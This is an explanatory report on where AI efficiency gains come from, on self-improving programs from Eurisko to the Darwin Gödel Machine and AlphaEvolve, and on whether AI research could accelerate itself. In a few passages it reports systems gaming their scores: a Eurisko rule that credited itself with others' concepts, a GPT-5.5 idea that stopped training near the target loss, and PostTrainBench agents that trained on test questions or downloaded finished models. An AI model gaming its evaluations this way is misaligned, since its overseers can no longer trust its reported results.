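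## Whether past gains in efficiency came from algorithms, data or scale

A common estimate is that by 2023 a language model could reach a given loss with about 1/22,000 of the training compute needed in 2012. Researchers disagree about whether most of that gain came from new algorithms, better training text or the growth of compute itself.

### Counting progress in saved compute

Researchers measure software progress by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^21, the new method is ten times as efficient. Multiplying a developer's actual compute by this gain gives the effective compute, which is the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. The gain usually includes every difference between the two methods except compute, so better training text counts too, although many people call the whole gain "algorithmic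 progress".

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of progress from the size, training data and loss of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took Hoffmann's scaling formula and let both penalties shrink with the year of publication, Y:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set the speed of progress. A later model then behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. If effective parameters double every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every T_C months, where

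1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, with doubling times of 24 and 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The best estimate from the real models was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the figure of 22,000 from this rate, as the total gain from 14.4 doublings of 8 months each. Over the same period, a doubling time of 14 months would give about a 300-fold gain, and one of 5 months would give about a 9-million-fold gain. Later researchers have therefore been trying to explain a number that could easily be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

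Even a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms would account for less of the improvement in performance than more compute and data. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, more compute and training data produced 60–95% of the improvement, and new algorithms produced the other 5–40%.

The method assumes that an improvement helps small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tested around 90 versions of their formula, and some that let the exponents change over time predicted new results almost as well, so historical data can't show whether improvements helped all models equally or large ones more. The method also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

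Other ways of measuring progress have different problems. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, found that published ranges for efficiency gains ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One method is to find newer models that match older ones with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to 244-million-fold in a year.

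The reviewer's own best guess, which includes training after the initial phase, is a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but their designs are too similar to explain a gain of that size.

### Two changes that gain more at larger scale

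Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing efficiency by training small models with and without particular improvements, a method called ablation, and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer ways of encoding each token's position in the text and of adjusting the weights. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

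The researchers started with the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at around 10^15 FLOP. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some improvements probably overlap. The researchers then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three changes they had not tested: mixture of experts, in which the network uses only some of its weights for each token (a factor of 2), better text (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6). The result was about 76, still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

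To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. As compute C grew, the transformer's loss above the floor E fell as C^(−0.093), and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39

so the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 times at one target loss and 29 times at a lower target that took more compute to reach.

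The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from Hoffmann's formula instead of training models. At 10^25 FLOP, Kaplan's rule would call for a model with 6.4 trillion parameters trained on only 260 billion tokens, and by this formula following Hoffmann's rule would be nearly 50 times as efficient. At the smaller budgets typical of 2023, the gain was modest:

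| Change, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The researchers think it could come from better data, untested innovations or errors in their exponents.

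The figure in the "everything else" row could also be too low at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture of experts a constant gain of 2, but its benefit may grow with scale too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the gain rises from 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP to 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The fitted lines match the experiments closely, but over that range small errors in their slopes would greatly change the estimated gain. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360.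 Hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap between them and transformers. The two changes still made up most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried, so that conclusion is more trustworthy than the total.

If they are right, "the rate of algorithmic progress" is a misleading phrase. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold by 2025, the method that Ho and colleagues used would record a further tenfold gain from algorithms, even though no algorithm had improved since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but is always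 twice that of ordinary transformers, so the annual rate of progress relative to transformers is zero.

Developers with little compute would also have gained much less from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain at 10^16 FLOP was only about 20 times over roughly a decade, whereas chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 32 times in ten years.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

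Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same web collection, so their experiments couldn't measure the value of better data. An experiment published in September 2026 measured this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public text collection and one public model recipe, meaning the network design and training settings. They then trained small models with combinations of recipe and collection.

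The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo 2, an open model, and the 2025 text was UltraFineWeb. Its makers started from a much larger part of the web and used a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

The researchers scored models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They didn't use loss because a model predicts text best when the text resembles its training data, so the comparison would have been unfair. They worked out how much less compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

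| Change from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOP | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |

The researchers also measured both changes together and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. The researchers describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding a fixed amount for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But this additive pattern in test scores does not imply that the compute savings multiply.

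The result depends a lot on the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the tests are written in ordinary English and more text such as patent applications is unlikely to help with them. A programming test could have ranked the collections quite differently. The researchers tuned few of the training settings, ran each combination in their full grid only once, and left out paid expert data and synthetic data.

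They also warn against concluding that most progress between 2019 and 2024 was data engineering. In their view, much of the work on model design made it possible to use more compute. Long training runs on many chips can fail because the weight changes become enormous or vanish, or because the chips run out of memory. A method that prevents this may be essential for a large model even if it doesn't help a small one.

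Careful selection of text may matter less for large models. A small model has little room for what it learns, so poor text takes up space that better text could use. A large model has room for more mediocre text, and a strict filter may leave so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Most of the collections in the experiment were also selected from the same web archive, so this kind of improvement can't continue indefinitely.

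### Why the results differ

One study attributes most of the gain to two changes in algorithms and the other attributes most of it to data, but they measured different things:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Recipe-and-text experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Measure | loss | scores on ten tests |
| Training text | the same collection | a new collection for each year |
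| LSTM to transformer | included | left out, since every recipe is a transformer |
| Balance of model size and data | included | left out, since every combination got its best balance |
| Largest training run | about 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP |

The 2026 recipe-and-text experiment left out the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Where the two studies overlap, their results are roughly similar. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the other changes improved efficiency 2.6 times, and the newer recipes in the experiment improved it 3.7 times. Both results suggest that the many refinements to the transformer have saved rather little compute, at least in small models.

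Data could then explain the remaining gap. Epoch AI's review credits the best argument for this to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by models and aimed at the tasks they want their models to do. They have also spent billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3 is far better than Meta's Llama 2, even though their designs are very similar.

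How much of this is real progress depends partly on the purpose of the model. If developers choose training text that resembles the tests, scores rise faster than general ability. Loss on an old collection can understate progress, because it doesn't reflect the benefit of text that is more useful but different from that collection. The gain from data may also be smaller in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the makers of a new one claimed a tenfold gain.

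Some of the gain from data comes from compute spent elsewhere. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the usual measure makes this look like an efficiency gain of more than 30 times.

Byrnes suggests how the parts might fit together, using nanochat, another of Karpathy's teaching programs. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down like this:

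6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding cheaper hardware, the software gain is 100-fold, and data is the largest part of it. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is no expert on training language models, so his estimate shows only that the explanation is possible. To check it, someone would have to retrain nanochat repeatedly, removing one of these improvements at a time.

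Gains from using chips more fully are easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips do 60% of the calculations they could do in theory. The company buys more chips, which have trouble exchanging data, and the figure drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold gain from software. But someone who also counts the full increase in chips will overstate the total gain, because the figure has only returned to its original level. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Such gains are also limited, because chips can't exceed 100% of their theoretical capacity.

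Epoch AI concludes in its review that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but doubts that they fully explain the measured gains. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. The two causes can also overlap, because better text might help large models more than small ones.

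The best evidence suggests that data contributed more than changes to the transformer to efficiency gains in small models since 2019. Over the longer period, the switch to the transformer probably brought the largest single gain, but estimates of how large that gain became depend on an extrapolation that nobody has tested.

### OpenAI's record of its own loss

All of these experiments used far less compute than leading models do. In November 2026, OpenAI published rare measurements from leading models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and reported the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

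overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of the typical probability a model gives to the correct token, that is a rise from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Code is much more predictable than ordinary writing, which is why these losses are so much lower than those of Chinchilla or Llama.

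*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling formulas, steady exponential growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly, so something else must have changed.

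But the earlier rate is an average over an uneven period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in just under four years, or about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is 2.6 times that average.

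gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation on LessWrong. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. In March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its technical problems, it could use the accumulated research and a large stock of new processors at the same time. On this account, two years of ordinary progress arrived within a few months. That seems a better starting assumption than a sudden sevenfold increase in the rate of discovery, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

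The published losses come from base models, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can't explain their fall. Both matter a great deal for ability, however, and pretraining loss doesn't capture their effects. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted the same limitation.

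It is much harder to separate compute, algorithms and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, since OpenAI's chart shows only dates. Nor can anyone reliably work backwards from the loss to the effective compute, because the floor E for OpenAI's code is unknown. With Hoffmann's exponents, the compute needed to reach a loss L is proportional to

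1/(L − E)^6.5

Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, but over 70 times as much if it were 0.6. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses.

The choice of test text adds another uncertainty. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers can still improve. If OpenAI raised that share, its models would get better at predicting the company's own code even if they learned nothing more about medicine or history. A change in how the models split text into tokens could also distort the comparison. GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary of tokens than GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If a file takes 1,000 tokens at an average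 loss of 0.90 per token, and a new vocabulary needs only 950, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will have an average loss of about 0.95. Without a correction, such a change could have made the stall after GPT-4 look worse than it was.

Two broader measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a second index, don't show the sharp change of trend that OpenAI's loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a research note in which METR offers a hypothesis to explain the difference. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model that makes good use of a long chain of reasoning could score well on tests without an unusually low loss, and gains in reasoning could have kept the indices rising while pretraining stalled.

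OpenAI could separate the causes by repeating the recipe-and-text experiment at a larger scale. It would train models with its 2023 and 2026 recipes, using each recipe on both its 2023 and 2026 text with several amounts of compute, and test all the models on code and other subjects. If the newer recipe's advantage grew with compute, as the LSTM experiments give reason to expect, that would be direct evidence that efficiency gains in modern models depend on scale. If the newer text helped with code but not with other subjects, part of the steep fall would be due to the choice of test.

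## What programs that improve themselves have changed so far

A program that improves an AI can change the software around a trained model, the low-level code that runs on the chips, the recipe for training a model, or the weights themselves. Researchers have built systems of all four kinds since 2025. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working program capable of recursive self-improvement. The best-known early attempt was Lenat's Eurisko, written decades before language models could rewrite programs.

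### Eurisko

Lenat's previous program, the Automated Mathematician, invented mathematical concepts by editing short programs, guided by hundreds of rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers but eventually stopped producing interesting concepts. Lenat blamed the rules, which stayed the same while the concepts moved further from the simple ones he had written them for.

In Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began in 1976, the rules could also change each other. Each rule was a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how useful it had been. If a rule kept wasting time, another rule might narrow the conditions for using it. Eurisko then tried the new version and raised or lowered its rating.

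After about five years of producing little, Eurisko had its best-known success in a game whose players design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered the rules, the program fought simulated battles overnight and adjusted its designs, and Lenat reviewed the results. In 1981 Eurisko won the national tournament with slow, heavily armoured ships that carried many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again the next year with a different fleet. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

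The game had exact rules and simulations that took little computing, so Eurisko could test a fleet easily. Testing a rule about rules was harder. One new rule got a very high rating by finding concepts that had already proved valuable and adding its own name to the list of their creators.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why Eurisko's self-improvement was difficult. Editing one of the Automated Mathematician's short programs often produced another meaningful concept, because Lisp, the language they were written in, was already close to mathematics. Eurisko's rules of thumb were longer, and most edits turned them into nonsense unless Lenat first designed a notation in which small changes made sense. He came to think that the deeper problem was a lack of everyday knowledge, and moved on to Cyc. On both explanations, Eurisko could rewrite its code but had too little knowledge of which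 changes were worth trying. Language models supply some of that knowledge, because they are trained on a great deal of human-written code.

### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

A coding agent consists of a language model and software that lets it run commands, edit files and keep working on a task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents rewrite their own software while the model's weights stayed fixed. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

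The system started with one agent that could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for editing single passages, and some made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best, which uses more inference compute. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, so that score overstated its ability by about 7 points.

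Two control runs tested the design. In the first, the original agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents never worked on their successors. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. This is good evidence that the better agents were also better at improving agents, as recursive self-improvement requires. The second control had no archive, and each version built on the latest one. A single bad change then made later improvements harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

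The researchers also put other models into the first and best agents from the SWE-bench run:

| Model | First agent | Best agent | Gain from new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |

The same software helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet four times as much as it helped o3-mini. With the first agent, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one, so poor software can hide an improvement in the weights.

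Much of the 30-point gain came from starting with a deliberately simple agent. In October 2024 Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a simple agent that engineers had designed more carefully. (Anthropic used all 500 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used 200.) Two weeks of self-modification brought the model to about the level that engineers had already reached. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. Better software probably helped a little, but most of the additional 30 points must have come from new weights.

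Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system. They also kept the archive and the method of choosing parents fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors: the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds itself new tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes work in which another group made the procedure for modifying the agent editable too. These changes give the agent more of its own code to rewrite but do not change its weights.

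### Faster code for the same chips

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that a computer can score. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a description of the problem and a simple first program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically also provides the evaluator, the code that scores the programs. Language models then alter some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

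Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better way of assigning jobs to its machines. Google Cloud reports that the new method recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It targets what VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources", such as idle processors in a machine that has run out of memory. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

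The result closest to self-improvement was a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy operation on the chips. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. If a kernel takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the share of total time saved is

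f · (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, f is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore save only about 5% of the training time. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many other parts.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is small compared with the growth in training compute. If that compute grows fourfold a year, as estimates cited by Kim and colleagues suggest, it grows by 1% in under three days. The saving in people's time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

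Gains can be much larger where people have done less tuning. daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a later Google DeepMind post, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled its transformer training speed. At Google, the system cut the storage that software takes up by 9%. These gains don't make a given set of weights more capable, but they free compute that a company can use to train better ones.

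The search loop isn't hard to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that used models with public weights and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. Setting up a good problem takes longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

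### Changing the training recipe

Agents that edit a training recipe can change what a model learns from the same data, but testing each edit requires a training run, so researchers use very small models. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets one such task with nanoGPT. The agent must reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, starting from a recipe that needs 3,325. It is not allowed to change the data, the network design or the amount of text per step, because those changes could reduce the number of steps without improving the optimizer, the part of the recipe that adjusts the weights.

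*AutoScientists* (2026) used nanochat and gave each experiment five minutes on one H100 chip. It measured results in bits per byte, a form of loss that doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens. A team of agents lowered this from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, or less than three hours of training. A single agent needed 65 experiments to reach the same level. When the single agent started from the team's best recipe, which scored 0.9777, it got no lower than 0.9783 in 100 more experiments, even though it had a list of ideas that had already failed.

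AI agents that improve training mostly reuse what people have discovered. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), each agent worked on one part of the training recipe and saw the others' measurements. One agent traced a slowdown to the code that runs attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other. In a run with a time limit, fixing such a fault lets the model train on more text. But the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer.

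METR tried a harder test in July 2026. Volunteers have competed since 2024 to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, so few easy improvements remain. From interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model, METR judged that cutting the time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six models try to improve on a recent record, spending up to $10,000 per model on running it and on chips.

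METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

| Model | Real speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a gain of about 4%, but that rate is very uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, so the agent would have beaten them over the whole budget. METR also thought its software wasted money, because experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not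 compute.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had the same software and chips as the newer models. They appeared to make progress, but this apparent progress disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because training times vary by chance. The newer models did make progress, and the difference came from their weights.

The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the newer models' ideas, though many were small adjustments that wouldn't help other models. One rejected idea, from GPT-5.5, stopped training part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. Like Eurisko's rule that credited itself with other rules' work, it improved the score but wasn't much use for anything else.

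METR also started some runs from a much older record and found that the models had seen later solutions in their training data. This is a reason for caution about other results on nanoGPT and nanochat, since an agent may be remembering a published improvement.

### Training new weights

Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents train a new model, because of the cost. Others have begun to let agents do post-training, the phases of training that come after a model has learned to predict text. In *Athanor* (2026), agents receive a base model and real chips, and plan days of training experiments. They have to improve six abilities at once without copying a stronger model. The final test uses questions that the agents never see.

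*AutoTrainess* (2026) also has language models train other language models, and names PostTrainBench as a test of this skill. In PostTrainBench's early 2026 tests, agents had ten hours on one H100 to train small open models. The best agent's models averaged about 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the original developers had post-trained. On a narrower test of using software functions, one agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developers' version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Agents have improved since then, so the gap may be smaller.

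These agents are large models that train much smaller ones. Their own weights don't change, so they don't improve. For the improvement to be recursive, an agent would have to help produce its own successor. This happens only inside the companies that build the largest models, and with many people involved. Yampolskiy calls improvement by such mixed teams of people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement.

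### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI published a second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it for tasks completed without human help:

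| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August–October) |

Better agents may not explain the whole rise, because researchers choose what to hand over and may have changed their choices. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output, and that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, so agents do not do 46% of the research. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The models' failure at the METR test-design task that Newsroom America reported also suggests that planning and judgement are harder to automate.

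OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. If they were right, a team with agents and 70 chips would do as well as one with 100 chips and no agents, so the agents would help as much as about 43% more compute. The question was hypothetical, but few other measurements directly compare better software with more processors.

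The largest estimate is for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This is far more than the 1.5% gain in the training competition would suggest, but Anthropic's researchers direct the agents, have stronger unreleased models and can work on parts of the process that people have tuned less.

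Outsiders can't check how METR divided the credit for the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the case relies heavily on an index that scores successive models, each with new weights. So even if AI caused most of the acceleration, much of its contribution came from helping people train new models, not from rewriting the code around an old one.

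## Whether a self-improving system would stay limited by compute or by data

Companies that use AI to build better AI also buy more chips, hire more people and pay for more data every year. So nobody has yet seen what happens when progress depends on better software alone. Economists study that case with models in which everything except the software stays fixed.

### The condition for acceleration

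Cunningham and colleagues measure software by its efficiency, A. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Let Ȧ be the amount by which A rises in a year, so that Ȧ/A is its growth rate. If A is 1% higher, Ȧ changes for two reasons:

- Earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. This direct effect changes Ȧ by a%.
- More efficient training produces a more able AI, which does better research. If 1% more efficiency raises ability by c%, and 1% more ability raises Ȧ by b%, Ȧ rises by a further b × c%.

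Numbers like a, b and c are called elasticities. When A rises by 1%, Ȧ rises by (a + b × c)%, so the growth rate Ȧ/A goes up only if

a + b × c > 1

If a were 1, the same team could improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has taken more and more researchers. In AI, feedback from the AI's own ability would have to make up the difference.

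In two invented cases, a is 0.4, b is 0.8, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The cases differ only in c.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04 |
| Second doubling | 1.15 years | 0.97 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 0.78 years |
| All ten doublings | 20 years | 9 years |

With a total of 0.8, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls toward zero. A company could still grow steadily by adding chips and people. With a total of 1.04, progress accelerates without outside help, but a thousandfold gain still takes nine years, so a total just above 1 falls far short of an explosion.

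### Is AI progress past the threshold?

To apply the condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assumed that both triple each year, which gives 1. The second is the extra research effort that a company gets from a slightly better AI. The third is how much ability rises with efficiency, which they put at about 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second number must therefore be at least

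1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 ≈ 4.

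Both figures could easily be wrong. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and is probably too high. It also refers to people's tasks, which are only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and the benefit has been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency and research inputs are growing. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which was the best guess in Epoch AI's review, the return to research doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Based on this calculation, it is more likely than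 not that AI progress couldn't yet sustain its own acceleration, but it might.

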